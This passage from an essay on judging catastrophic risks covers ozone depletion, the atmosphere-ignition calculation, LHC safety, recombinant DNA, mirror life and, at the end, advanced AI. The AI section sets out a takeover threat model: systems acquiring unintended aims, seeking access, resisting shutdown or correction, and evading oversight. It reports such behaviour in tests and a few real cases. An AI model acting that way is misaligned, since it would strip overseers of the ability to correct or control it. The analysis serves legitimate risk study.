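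The complete phase-out owed much more to observation. In March 1988, after an international review had found losses outside Antarctica too, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. Governments agreed in 1990 to end production in industrial countries by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date up to 1996. The theory seems to have made a treaty possible and largely determined what it would restrict. It also gave scientists a likely explanation for the Antarctic hole when it was reported in 1985. The discovery of the hole probably made the treaty come sooner and certainly helped to make it stricter.

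### Recovery so far

Countries have phased out nearly 99 per cent of the banned substances, according to UNEP (2022). The last full scientific assessment, also from 2022, projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere if current policies continued. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* gives these dates and reports that ozone-depleting substances over the Antarctic have fallen by about a third since 2000, measured relative to their levels before the hole. The next full assessment is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

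The size of the hole in a single year is a poor measure of progress. WMO (2026) ranks the 2025 hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. The 2026 hole was the seventh largest by area since satellite monitoring began in 1979, averaging about 25 million square kilometres from early September to the end of October. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat attributes this mainly to an unusually strong polar vortex. In ABC News' *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026), the ozone scientist Paul Newman estimates that the hole would have been 1 to 2 million square miles (2.6 to 5.2 million square kilometres) larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had been at their 2000 levels. The article also says that researchers expect the hole to recover by the 2070s, slightly later than the 2022 assessment projected.

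The treaty exempts ozone-depleting substances that factories use as raw materials for other chemicals, because its drafters assumed that only about 0.5 per cent would escape. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, find that these emissions are slowing the recovery. According to their figures, reported in Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026), about 3.6 per cent now escapes, and the use of these raw materials rose by 163 per cent between 2000 and 2024 instead of declining as expected.

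At current rates, this could delay recovery in the middle latitudes by 7 years (range 6 to 11), to about 2073. That implies a date of about 2066 without the delay, so the study must measure recovery differently from the assessment that gave 2040. The protocol's members discussed the exempt substances in November 2025 but postponed a decision (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, 2025).

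## Igniting the atmosphere and the Large Hadron Collider: fears answered by calculation

Molina and Rowland used chemistry to predict harm. Physicists have used similar reasoning to argue that a feared disaster could not happen, first with the atomic bomb and later with particle colliders. Nobody could settle these fears by trial and error, because one failure would have ended the world.

### The worry of 1942

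In 1941 Enrico Fermi suggested to Edward Teller that a fission explosion, which splits heavy nuclei, might be hot enough to start fusion in deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Fusion joins light nuclei and releases energy. Teller, Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and several other physicists discussed the idea at Berkeley in July 1942, according to *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023). If a bomb could ignite deuterium, it might also ignite the nitrogen in the air.

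Teller raised this possibility with colleagues, and Bethe dismissed it at once. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, took it more seriously. HotAir's *The fear that a nuclear bomb could ignite the atmosphere* (2019) repeats an account by the novelist Pearl Buck, in which Compton told Robert Oppenheimer that all work should stop if there was even the slightest chance of it. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* gives the remark as "Better to accept the slavery of the Nazis". Buck's account is second-hand and dates from years later, so the wording may not be exact.

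Konopinski then worked on the problem at Los Alamos, the bomb laboratory. Bethe said in a 1991 interview, quoted by the Physics Forums user undefined314, that Konopinski's work had "put the question really at rest". HotAir dates the resulting report to six months before the first nuclear test in July 1945, but the surviving report is from 1946. The people who approved the test presumably relied on earlier versions of the calculation.

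### Energy gained and energy lost

In the 1946 report, known as LA-602, Konopinski, Marvin and Teller treated the air like any other fuel. A fire spreads only if the burning part releases energy faster than it loses it. The reaction they feared most was between two nitrogen nuclei, because the other main gases in air are more stable. The energy gained each second, per nitrogen nucleus, is

gain = ½ *N*⟨*σv*⟩*Q*,

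where *N* is the number of nitrogen nuclei in a cubic centimetre (about 4 × 10¹⁹), *v* is the speed at which two of them approach each other, and *Q* is the energy from one reaction. The cross-section *σ* is the effective size of the target that one nucleus presents to another. The angle brackets mean an average over all the collisions, and the half is there because each reaction uses up two nuclei.

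Nobody had measured *σ* for nitrogen striking nitrogen, so the three physicists deliberately exaggerated the danger wherever they were unsure. In their most pessimistic version, they assumed that any two nuclei that touched would react and that every reaction would release 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV), a high figure for such reactions.

The hot gas loses energy mainly through radiation. Hot nuclei pass energy to the electrons around them, and the electrons give off radiation as they swerve past nuclei. Air is so transparent to this radiation that it escapes without keeping the gas hot.

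Losses exceeded gains at every temperature, but the margin shrank as the air got hotter. Just above a temperature of 10 MeV, or roughly 116 billion degrees, losses were only about 1.6 times gains, which the authors called disquieting.

A bomb would also have to heat enough air. In a small volume, the fast particles from each reaction would escape before heating it, so the hot region would need a radius of about 57 metres. Heating just the nuclei in that sphere to 10 MeV would take about 23,000 megatons of energy (a megaton is the energy of a million tons of TNT). To release that much energy, a fission bomb would have to burn more than a thousand tonnes of material completely, and the authors estimated that at most 1 per cent of its energy would heat the air in the required way. They thought a fusion bomb might be more dangerous, because less of its energy would turn into radiation. But if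 a large region started to burn, radiation would collide with hot electrons on its way out and carry off still more energy, which should put the reaction out within a few hundred metres.

Konopinski, Marvin and Teller acknowledged that the air might burn in a more complicated way than the simple advancing wave they had analysed. They also acknowledged that even a reaction that stopped after a few hundred metres might cause a worldwide catastrophe through shock and radioactive contamination. They concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread, but that the argument was complex, lacked a satisfactory experimental basis and needed further work. Their summary is less consistent, describing a chain reaction first as unlikely and then as impossible.

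### Castle Bravo

In the Castle Bravo test of 1 March 1954, the United States detonated a fusion bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* gives the predicted yield as 6 to 7 megatons and the actual yield as 15. Brookings' *Castle Bravo* gives a prediction of 5 to 6 megatons, so the bomb was between two and three times as powerful as expected. Fallout spread over 7,000 square miles and irradiated islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died.

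The usual explanation is that the designers left out a reaction. The bomb's fuel contained two forms of lithium, lithium-6 and lithium-7. A neutron hitting lithium-6 produces tritium, which fuses readily with deuterium. The designers supposedly assumed that lithium-7 would do nothing, but fast neutrons can make tritium from it too. Ord and colleagues use this as their main example of a model that was too narrow.

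The lithium-7 explanation is probably wrong. Bates and Chadwick (2024), in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, agree that scientists knew little about the lithium-7 reaction before the test. For one part of the reaction, the estimate rose from 50 millibarns in March 1954 to 325 by July. But when they recalculated the explosion with modern Los Alamos codes, they found that lithium-7 contributed little to the yield. Colleagues at the Livermore laboratory ran their own codes and got similar results. Bates and Chadwick suspect an error in how the original model described materials under extreme pressure, and they say the real reason may never be fully understood. Their article gives the conclusion without the detailed calculations, so outsiders must take some of this on trust. Still, the two laboratories have the best data, and Los Alamos was correcting a story repeated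 in its own documents.

Even with its extra yield, Bravo was far too small to ignite the air, since 15 megatons is less than a thousandth of 23,000 megatons. The extra yield is better evidence of how far specialists can miss when they calculate something new. Their error was larger than the factor of 1.6 at the narrowest point in LA-602. But the bomb's designers were estimating the most likely yield, which can miss in either direction, while Konopinski, Marvin and Teller were calculating a limit and chose assumptions that overstated the danger. An ordinary error in a reaction rate would therefore probably not have changed their conclusion, though a process they had not thought of could still have overturned it.

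### Collisions that nature has already run

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, smashes protons together at higher energies than any earlier machine. Before it started, some people feared it could make a microscopic black hole that would swallow the Earth. Others feared it could make strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter containing many "strange" quarks as well as the two kinds in ordinary nuclei. A stable strangelet with the wrong electric charge might convert every nucleus it touched into more strange matter.

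The physicists who answered these fears had a resource that LA-602 had not used. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have been striking the Earth since it formed. When one with energy *E* hits a proton at rest, the energy available to make new particles is about

√(2*E* × *mc*²),

where *mc*² is the energy contained in the proton's mass. A cosmic ray of 10¹⁷ electronvolts therefore matches the LHC's design energy of 14 trillion electronvolts.

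According to *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008), about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ such cosmic rays hit each square centimetre of the Earth every second. Over the Earth's whole surface and its 4.5 billion years, that makes more than 3 × 10²² collisions. The LHC's two largest detectors were each expected to see about 10¹⁷ collisions in their planned lifetimes, so the Earth has already undergone the equivalent of about 100,000 LHC programmes. The Sun has undergone the equivalent of about a billion, and all the stars in the visible universe together about 10³¹.

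In this way, a frequency from nature can be applied to a new machine. If each programme had a chance *p* of destroying the planet, the chance of surviving *n* of them would be (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* at one in 10,000 and *n* at 100,000, that chance is less than one in 20,000, so the Earth's survival would be very surprising.

But people can exist only on a planet that has survived, so they would see a long record of survival even if such collisions were dangerous. Tegmark and Bostrom pointed this out in 2005, when RHIC, an American collider, had been running for five years based on a safety report that had ignored the problem. According to Ord and colleagues, Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for it with a model of when planets form and still put the risk from accelerators below one in a trillion a year. Evidence from distant stars also helps, because people could exist here even if stars elsewhere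 were collapsing.

### Slow black holes and dense stars

Using the frequency of cosmic-ray collisions to judge the LHC's risk also assumes that the two kinds of collision are equivalent. A cosmic ray hits a nearly stationary target, so whatever it creates keeps moving at close to the speed of light. The LHC's beams meet head-on, and some of what they create could be slow enough for the Earth's gravity to hold it. A slow black hole might settle inside the planet and grow, even if fast ones had passed through without doing harm.

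Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, took this objection seriously. They explained that the LHC could make a black hole only if space has extra dimensions that strengthen gravity at tiny distances. Even then, quantum theory predicts that the black hole should decay almost instantly by emitting particles, known as Hawking radiation. Few physicists doubt that this radiation exists, but nobody has observed it directly, so they worked out what would happen without it.

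Electric forces would stop a charged black hole inside the Earth or the Sun, even one that started at cosmic-ray speed, so the long lives of both bodies are good evidence that charged black holes are harmless. Only gravity would act on a neutral black hole, which could pass through either body, so the Earth's survival is almost no evidence that neutral ones are harmless.

White dwarfs and neutron stars, the dense remains of stars, would stop neutral black holes as well. Giddings and Mangano calculated the fastest a black hole could grow inside the Earth and the slowest it could grow inside a dense star.

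| Dimensions of spacetime, including time | Fastest growth in the Earth | What dense stars show |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Short | White dwarfs about as heavy as the Sun would last a few thousand years at most |
| 6 | Tens of thousands of years | White dwarfs would die comparably fast |
| 7 | 6 to 80 billion years | Heavy white dwarfs would last a few hundred million years at most |
| 8 or more | About 100 billion years | Neutron stars would be gone within about 10 million years |

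Astronomers know of white dwarfs and neutron stars more than a billion years old. The calculation also covers cases in which the extra dimensions are curved, where the danger depends on the distance at which gravity returns to its ordinary strength. If that distance is below about 20 nanometres, a black hole would need longer than the Sun's natural lifetime to do noticeable damage to the Earth. If it is above about 1.5 nanometres, black holes would already have destroyed these old white dwarfs. The two ranges overlap, so they leave no dangerous case.

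Ellis and colleagues answered the fear of strangelets mainly with results from RHIC. Collisions of heavy nuclei there behave like a furnace at about 1.6 trillion degrees, and a strangelet should break up at a small fraction of that temperature. Ellis and colleagues compared making one to producing an ice cube in a furnace. Strangelets also need a surplus of matter over antimatter, and this surplus shrinks as collision energy rises, so the LHC should be less likely than RHIC to make them. The first thousand or so collisions of heavy nuclei at the LHC would allow an initial test of the furnace model.

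*The Black Hole Case* (2009), an article on how courts might handle the dispute over the LHC's safety, points out that CERN's 2003 review relied on black holes evaporating, while its 2008 review relied on cosmic rays. It also fairly criticises the 2008 review for claiming "no conceivable danger", which went further than Giddings and Mangano had. The change of argument made the case for safety stronger, because the new argument covered the possibility that black holes did not evaporate, although replacing the main argument and keeping the conclusion can look like rationalising. A better reason for caution is that four of the 2008 review's five authors worked at CERN, and one of them was Mangano.

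### A formula for flawed arguments

How much should an argument like this reassure anyone? Ord and colleagues put their point about hidden flaws into a formula. Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the statement that the argument is sound. Either *A* is true or it isn't, so

P(*X*) = P(*X* and *A*) + P(*X* and not *A*).

By the definition of conditional probability, P(*X* and *A*) equals P(*X*|*A*)P(*A*), where P(*X*|*A*) is the probability of *X* if *A* is true. Treating the other term the same way gives

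P(*X*) = P(*X*|*A*)P(*A*) + P(*X*|not *A*)P(not *A*).

A safety report supplies only P(*X*|*A*). Take the earlier example of a reported one in a billion (about the yearly chance that experts give for a large asteroid impact) and one flawed argument in a thousand. If the chance of catastrophe given a flaw is also one in a thousand, then

P(*X*) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶,

or just over one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure.

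It is not pessimistic to assume that one argument in a thousand is flawed. One statistical study estimated that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted. Physics papers may have fewer flaws, but an influential estimate that put the strangelet risk at RHIC below two in a billion a year took about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the argument would have about a 0.3 per cent chance of containing an error.

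To judge an argument's reliability, Ord and colleagues split it into theory, model and calculation:

P(*A*) = P(*T*) × P(*M*|*T*) × P(*C*).

*T* means that the background theory is good enough for the purpose, *M* that the model built from it is too, and *C* that the calculations are correct. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old was a theory failure, because nobody yet knew that radioactivity heats the planet. The ozone models of the early 1980s were a model failure, because they left out reactions on cloud particles. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 to a calculation failure, because one piece of software used imperial units and another used metric ones. Castle Bravo may still be a model failure if Bates and Chadwick's suspicion is right, though for a different reason from the one Ord and colleagues gave.

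### When the formula raises or lowers an estimate

Rearranging the formula shows how far a possible flaw should move an estimate:

P(*X*) − P(*X*|*A*) = P(not *A*) × [P(*X*|not *A*) − P(*X*|*A*)].

Allowing for a possible flaw in the argument raises the estimate if the catastrophe would be more likely were the argument flawed, and lowers it if the catastrophe would be less likely. When a report gives one in a billion, almost any other figure is higher, so doubt nearly always raises the estimate. Doubt about a confident prediction of disaster usually lowers it. Suppose an argument implies a 90 per cent chance of disaster but has a 30 per cent chance of being flawed, and the chance of disaster would be 10 per cent if it were. The overall chance is then 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3, or 66 per cent. Finding the flaw would lower this only to 10 per cent, because a bad argument for a disaster is not evidence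 of safety.

The difficulty is that the result depends heavily on P(*X*|not *A*), the chance of catastrophe if the argument fails, which the formula does not supply. In the one-in-a-billion example, lowering this figure from one in a thousand to one in a million would reduce the total from about one in a million to about two in a billion.

Ord and colleagues encountered this problem with the LHC. They supposed, for illustration, that society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from the project. With 6.5 billion people alive at the time, the probability of disaster, P(*X*), would have to stay below about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. Even if the safety argument had only a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 per cent. They thought it overly bold to assume a figure that low without a substantive argument, and concluded that the 2008 review should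 not be the last word on the LHC's safety.

They were right that the review had not addressed this, but 0.15 per cent may not be a demanding limit. A mistake about white dwarfs, for example, would not create extra dimensions or stop black holes from decaying. Someone who thinks the disaster needs several unlikely things to be true at once can reasonably put P(*X*|not *A*) far lower, while someone who thinks physicists understand little about such energies will put it higher. No data can show which of them is right. The LHC has run since 2009 without any such disaster, but that was almost certain even if the risk was one in a million.

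Independent arguments make the risk estimate depend less on this unknown figure. If two independent arguments each have a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. Assuming the same one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if every argument is flawed, the second argument lowers the risk from one in a million to one in a billion. The gain is smaller if the arguments share a theory or a data set, because one mistake could invalidate both.

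The LHC case has some of this independence, since the evidence from old stars does not depend on Hawking radiation. The arguments about charge and evaporation are linked, because black holes would lose their charge through a quantum process much like the one that makes them evaporate, but this link helps the case for safety. If physicists are wrong about both processes, black holes would stay charged, and the survival of the Earth and Sun would already be evidence that they are harmless. The danger requires black holes to lose their charge without evaporating, and Giddings and Mangano knew of no consistent theory in which that happens.

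Several arguments from the same small group of experts may also contain the same oversights. Ord and colleagues therefore recommend that other people repeat the calculations, and that a "red team" try to show that the danger is real while a "blue team" makes an objective assessment.

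## Recombinant DNA and mirror life: scientists warning about their own research

Most of the physicists who wrote the LHC's 2008 safety review were defending their own laboratory's machine. In 1974, by contrast, a group of American biologists warned that experiments in their own field might spread disease and asked colleagues everywhere to hold off on them.

The experiments involved recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining DNA from different sources, often different species. Enzymes cut a stretch of DNA out of one organism and attach it to a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy along with their own. Bacteria that take up the plasmid then copy the new gene each time they divide, and scientists can get some of them to produce proteins such as insulin.

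### The chain feared in 1974

The usual host was *Escherichia coli*, or *E. coli*, a bacterium that also lives in the human gut. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, had been working with DNA from SV40, a monkey virus. SV40 seemed harmless in monkeys, but Time's *Shaping Life In the Lab* reports that it caused tumours in mice and hamsters and had turned human cells cancerous in the test tube. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, Berg's colleague Robert Pollack worried that the tumour genes might get into *E. coli* and endanger laboratory workers. Berg could not be certain that his staff were safe, so he stopped the work.

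By the summer of 1973 Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and their colleagues had put a gene for antibiotic resistance into *E. coli*, where it worked. Other scientists began asking for plasmids, and some wanted to do the kind of tumour-virus experiment that Berg had given up. "I was really shocked," Berg recalls in Time's *Doomsday*.

In July 1974 Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1974), set out their concern in a letter to the journal Science. *E. coli* can exchange genes with other bacteria, including some that cause disease, so new DNA might spread widely with unpredictable effects. For that to end in an epidemic, several things had to happen in turn:

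P(epidemic) = P(escape) × P(survival) × P(spread) × P(disease),

where each probability assumes that the earlier steps have already happened. If any one of the four is close to zero, so is the product. Nobody in 1974 had good figures for them, and the letter said that the concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

The letter asked scientists to defer two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. It also asked for a programme of safety experiments and an international meeting. Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine says that all of them observed the pause. The signatories included Cohen and Boyer, who were giving up some of their own experiments. This suggests they were sincere,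 though they could still have misjudged the risk.

### Asilomar and the containment rules

About 150 scientists met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 to decide whether to end the pause. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues reported in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975) that most of the work should go ahead, with containment matched to the estimated risk. They said the precautions should be strictest at first and change as evidence came in. They also said a few experiments should still wait, including any with DNA from highly dangerous microbes or with toxin genes.

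The statement said that estimates of risk would be "difficult and intuitive at first". It also listed what biologists needed to find out, such as how well laboratory bacteria survive outside the laboratory and whether added DNA helps or hinders them. The list made the warning much easier to check than most long-range warnings, because other people knew which results ought to change the rules.

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of the research, issued guidelines in June 1976. They were stricter than the Asilomar recommendations, according to the official notice *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research*. They assigned each type of experiment a level of physical containment, from P1 to P4, and a level of biological containment, from EK1 to EK3.

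| Level | Main requirement |
|---|---|
| P1 | Standard microbiological practice |
| P2 | A few extra precautions, such as avoiding aerosols |
| P3 | A laboratory under negative air pressure, so that air flows in |
| P4 | Airlocks, protective clothing and showers on leaving |
| EK1 | *E. coli* K-12, a standard laboratory strain that is unlikely to colonise the human bowel |
| EK2 | K-12 weakened so that about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside |
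| EK3 | An EK2 strain whose safety researchers have confirmed by feeding it to animals |

Even at the EK2 survival rate, about 10,000 bacteria might survive a spill of one litre of dense culture, which can hold about a trillion. The system therefore relied on safeguards at more than one step.

### Testing the links separately

Researchers could test whether K-12 survives in people without putting any dangerous gene into it. A British team did this with volunteers and reported in Nature in 1975 that swallowed K-12 usually disappeared from the gut within days. A strain that dies out so quickly has little chance to spread, although it might still pass a plasmid to hardier bacteria in the gut.

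At the NIH, Mark Israel, Hardy Chan, Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin tested a later step, whether bacteria carrying a tumour virus's genes could infect an animal. They used polyoma, which infects mice very easily and causes tumours in hamsters. If bacteria could deliver any virus's DNA in working order, testing polyoma in mice was a good way to detect it.

The researchers needed a baseline for how infectious the viral DNA was on its own. Israel, Chan and colleagues (1979), in *Biological activity of polyoma viral DNA in mice and hamsters*, found that injected viral DNA was 10,000 to 100,000 times less efficient at infecting mice than the complete virus. Even so, injecting between a ten-thousandth and a thousandth of a microgram was typically enough to infect a mouse. Mice that ate microgram quantities, at least a thousand times as much, did not become infected.

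For the main experiment, the team inserted polyoma DNA into plasmids in a weakened K-12 strain and gave mice the live bacteria, some by mouth and some by injection. None became infected. Some forms of the purified recombinant DNA did infect mice by injection, notably those with two copies of the viral genome end to end, so joining the DNA to a plasmid or bacterial virus had not made it harmless in every form. The mice given live bacteria escaped infection because the bacteria delivered the DNA very poorly. In an earlier test with a similar result, Szeto, Hamer and colleagues (1977), in *Cloning of cauliflower mosaic virus (CLMV) DNA in Escherichia coli*, found that a plasmid carrying that virus's DNA did not infect test plants.

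Critics objected to how the NIH had chosen its tests. In Grist, the historian Susan Wright cites the transcript of a planning meeting at which one participant called the choice "molecular politics, not molecular biology" and another said that using known pathogens made more scientific sense but would be a political mistake. Wright adds that the weakened bacteria gave some test animals tumours and that no major journal published this result. The claim about publication appears to be wrong, because in September 1979 Science published the team's paper on tumour tests in hamsters. The criticism of the choice of tests is stronger, because a weakened strain carrying a mouse virus can't show what a hardy gut strain would do with a toxin gene.

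Still, these tests were more informative than the field's safety record at the time. Researchers had carried out more than 250 recombinant DNA investigations by 1978. If none had caused illness, that alone would rule out only a risk above about 1.2 per cent per investigation, at 95 per cent confidence, which is a very weak limit for something that might start an epidemic.

### Looser rules and a dispute about the lesson

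*The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982), a briefing for Congress, describes how the NIH relaxed its rules in stages. A revision in December 1978 made the guidelines easier to amend. In January 1980 the NIH lowered the physical containment for many experiments with K-12, the host in about 80 per cent of studies, and in July 1981 it exempted K-12 research altogether. The first revision came a few months before the main polyoma papers, so those papers cannot have been the only reason the NIH relaxed its rules. General experience and the evidence on K-12 also mattered.

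David Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter, proposed in 1981 to turn the guidelines into a voluntary code. The NIH's advisory committee eventually voted 17 to 3 for a version that kept the guidelines mandatory at institutions with NIH funding. The people who knew the evidence best still disagreed about how much caution it justified.

Johnson reports that by 1982 many people thought the early risk estimates had been exaggerated. Talbot (1983) still called the risks hypothetical in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*. Defenders of the pause reply that it slowed research only briefly, and that shared rules then let the work go ahead safely and reassured the public. Good outcomes under strict rules do not alone show whether the rules prevented harm, but the polyoma and K-12 tests give independent reasons to think the danger was small.

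The defence justifies the pause better than the restrictions that followed. The pause lasted seven months and gave scientists time to plan the tests. The restrictions on K-12 lasted five years, though the original guidelines had proved stricter than necessary by 1978. But the letter had claimed only that nobody knew the risk, which was true.

Another criticism is that Asilomar addressed accidents but not deliberate misuse. The summary statement does not discuss misuse, and weakened bacteria are no safeguard against someone who chooses to use stronger ones. In June 1982 the advisory committee declined to add a ban on using recombinant DNA for biological weapons, because the 1972 convention already prohibited such weapons. But the Soviet Union had joined the convention and was still secretly running a large weapons programme, which an NIH rule would not have stopped either.

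### The warning about mirror life

Many biological molecules can take left-handed and right-handed forms, which are mirror images of each other. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed units. A mirror organism would use the opposite forms throughout. None exists, and evolution could not produce one from existing life, because it would have to reverse all these molecules at once.

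*Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe et al.), published in Science in December 2024, warned that nobody should create a mirror organism. Its 38 authors included people who had hoped to do so. Two of them, Adamala and Glass, explain in *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn* that they had started developing a mirror cell in about 2018. Like Berg, they were arguing against their own project, but they were giving up less than he did because theirs was still so far from success.

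Adamala and colleagues' argument also depends on a chain of events. Someone would have to build a mirror bacterium, and it would have to find food outside the laboratory. It would also have to escape the immune defences of people, animals or plants, and the viruses and predators that normally keep bacteria in check. It could then spread like an invasive species and cause lethal infections in many kinds of host. Medicines and resistant crops could protect only a fraction of what was at risk, they add, because nobody could deploy them across whole ecosystems.

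Some of these steps have experimental support. Many ordinary bacteria grow well on nutrients that have no handedness, and their mirror versions should be able to do the same. Immune systems recognise invaders largely by molecular shape. In experiments, mirror proteins resisted being cut into the fragments that immune cells need and did not reliably trigger antibodies. Ordinary bacteria regularly get through small breaks in the skin and gut, and healthy animals survive because their defences clear them.

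The later steps are extrapolations. A whole bacterium presents the body with far more than a single protein does, and nobody has seen an immune system respond to a mirror bacterium. Such a bacterium would also start with less food than its natural competitors. Adamala and colleagues say mirror bacteria would "likely" evade many defences, but say only that they themselves "cannot rule out" lethal infections across a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, and they give no probability for either.

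With recombinant DNA, researchers could put the feared combination into a weakened strain and feed it to mice, and a bad result would have made some of the mice sick. The equivalent test for mirror life requires creating the organism itself. Adamala and colleagues argue that once even a carefully disabled version existed, removing its safeguards would be comparatively easy, and others could copy the method. Researchers can still safely study how immune systems react to individual mirror molecules. A strong immune response would seriously weaken the warning, which depends on that response being weak. Without a strong response, researchers still wouldn't know how a whole organism would behave in the wild.

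### Objections and decisions

Ting Zhu, a biochemist in Hangzhou who works on mirror-image molecules, supports a cautious approach but does not expect anyone to make a complete mirror bacterium in the foreseeable future, according to Chemistry World's *Pause work on ‘mirror life’, recommends panel of international experts*. Adamala and colleagues think mirror bacteria are at least a decade away, while *The story of mirror life* (2025) gives estimates of 10 to 50 years. In 2026 researchers at the University of Minnesota assembled a synthetic cell of ordinary handedness that grew and divided for a few generations. The cell is not alive in the usual sense, but it makes the longest estimates seem less reliable.

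*Опасность зеркальной жизни*, an article on the Russian-language news site kz24.news, reports a more fundamental doubt raised by British scientific advisers. The reversed structure that hides a bacterium from the immune system might also make it worse at infecting ordinary cells. Adamala and colleagues partly anticipated this. They think that if the immune response is weak enough, a mirror bacterium might kill its host simply by multiplying inside the body, without any special means of attack. That is plausible, but nobody has been able to fully test whether the immune response would be that weak.

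Institutions have mostly sided with the warning. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, by co-hosts of a September 2026 conference on mirror life in Singapore, describes the main responses. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee has called for a precautionary global moratorium. In March 2026 the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board called the risks "extraordinarily high" and recommended a global forum to develop rules. In July the United States classed the creation of mirror organisms as dangerous gain-of-function research (work that could make organisms more harmful) and barred federal funding for it. No binding worldwide ban exists, and much privately funded work falls outside the limits on public funding.

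The cost-loss rule favours these decisions even for someone who thinks the feared outcome is unlikely. A mirror bacterium would have few foreseeable benefits that scientists could not get in other ways, so they would lose little by not making one. The case against making one therefore depends less on multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous loss.

Governments would block more useful research if they also restricted the steps that lead towards such an organism. Adamala and colleagues would prohibit making a full set of mirror genes or proteins but would allow most research on individual mirror molecules. Some of that research already helps patients. Etelcalcetide, a drug for people on dialysis, consists almost entirely of right-handed amino acids. The Straits Times reports that scientists have not agreed on which earlier steps to restrict, because many of the methods that could lead to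 a mirror bacterium also produce useful medicines.

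## Advanced AI: the argument from mechanism and the evidence for its steps

Like the warning about mirror life, the warning about advanced AI describes a chain of events that nobody has seen from start to finish. In this scenario, AI systems escape human control and do enormous harm while pursuing aims that nobody meant to give them. An aim here is an outcome that a system's behaviour reliably works towards, whether or not the system has wishes or is conscious.

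| Step | Evidence by late October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Systems can act alone for long periods | Measured, up to the limit of the tests |
| Training gives them aims that their developers did not intend | Unwanted behaviour measured in training, lasting aims inferred |
| Such aims give reasons to gain access and avoid correction | Shown in tests, with a few cases in ordinary work |
| Oversight fails | Temporary failures observed, lasting failure inferred |
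| The harm is large and hard to reverse | Inferred |

The argument predates the systems it describes. Steve Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) argued that even a chess-playing robot, unless carefully designed, would resist being switched off, break into other machines and acquire resources, because doing so would help it win. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) developed the idea that many of the same intermediate steps are useful for very different goals. Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) divided the argument into separate premises, so that readers could accept some and doubt others. Researchers can now test some steps of the argument separately.

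### How long systems can work alone

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures capability with a "time horizon". It gives a model many tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long each would take a skilled person. It then fits a curve to the results:

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*),

where *p* is the model's chance of completing a task, *t* is the time a skilled person needs, and *β* sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half, so *h* is the model's 50 per cent time horizon.

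METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives a time horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. In May 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more.

This step has the best measurements of any in the argument, but METR regards values above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks. The engineers on the Ahr had a similar problem when they extended a curve beyond the largest floods in their record. The growth rate is also uncertain. In the January figures, the horizon doubled every 89 days from 2024 on, but about every 196 days since 2019. Starting from 16 hours, a year of growth would give about 275 hours at the faster rate and 58 at the slower one. METR also corrected its method in March 2026, which lowered some recent values by up to a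 fifth.

If *β* were 1, a model with a 16-hour horizon, which succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person 16 hours, would be 99 per cent reliable only on tasks that take a person up to about 10 minutes. This limit matters a lot for a plan that a single mistake would ruin, but less when thousands of copies of the model can try and share what works.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, object to drawing large conclusions from capability alone. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) argues that organisations adopt new technology slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous, so society will have time to adapt. This is a good reason not to expect AI to run power stations soon after it passes a test. But slow adoption protects us less if the trouble starts inside the company that develops the system, as it did at OpenAI in July 2026.

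### The break-in at Hugging Face

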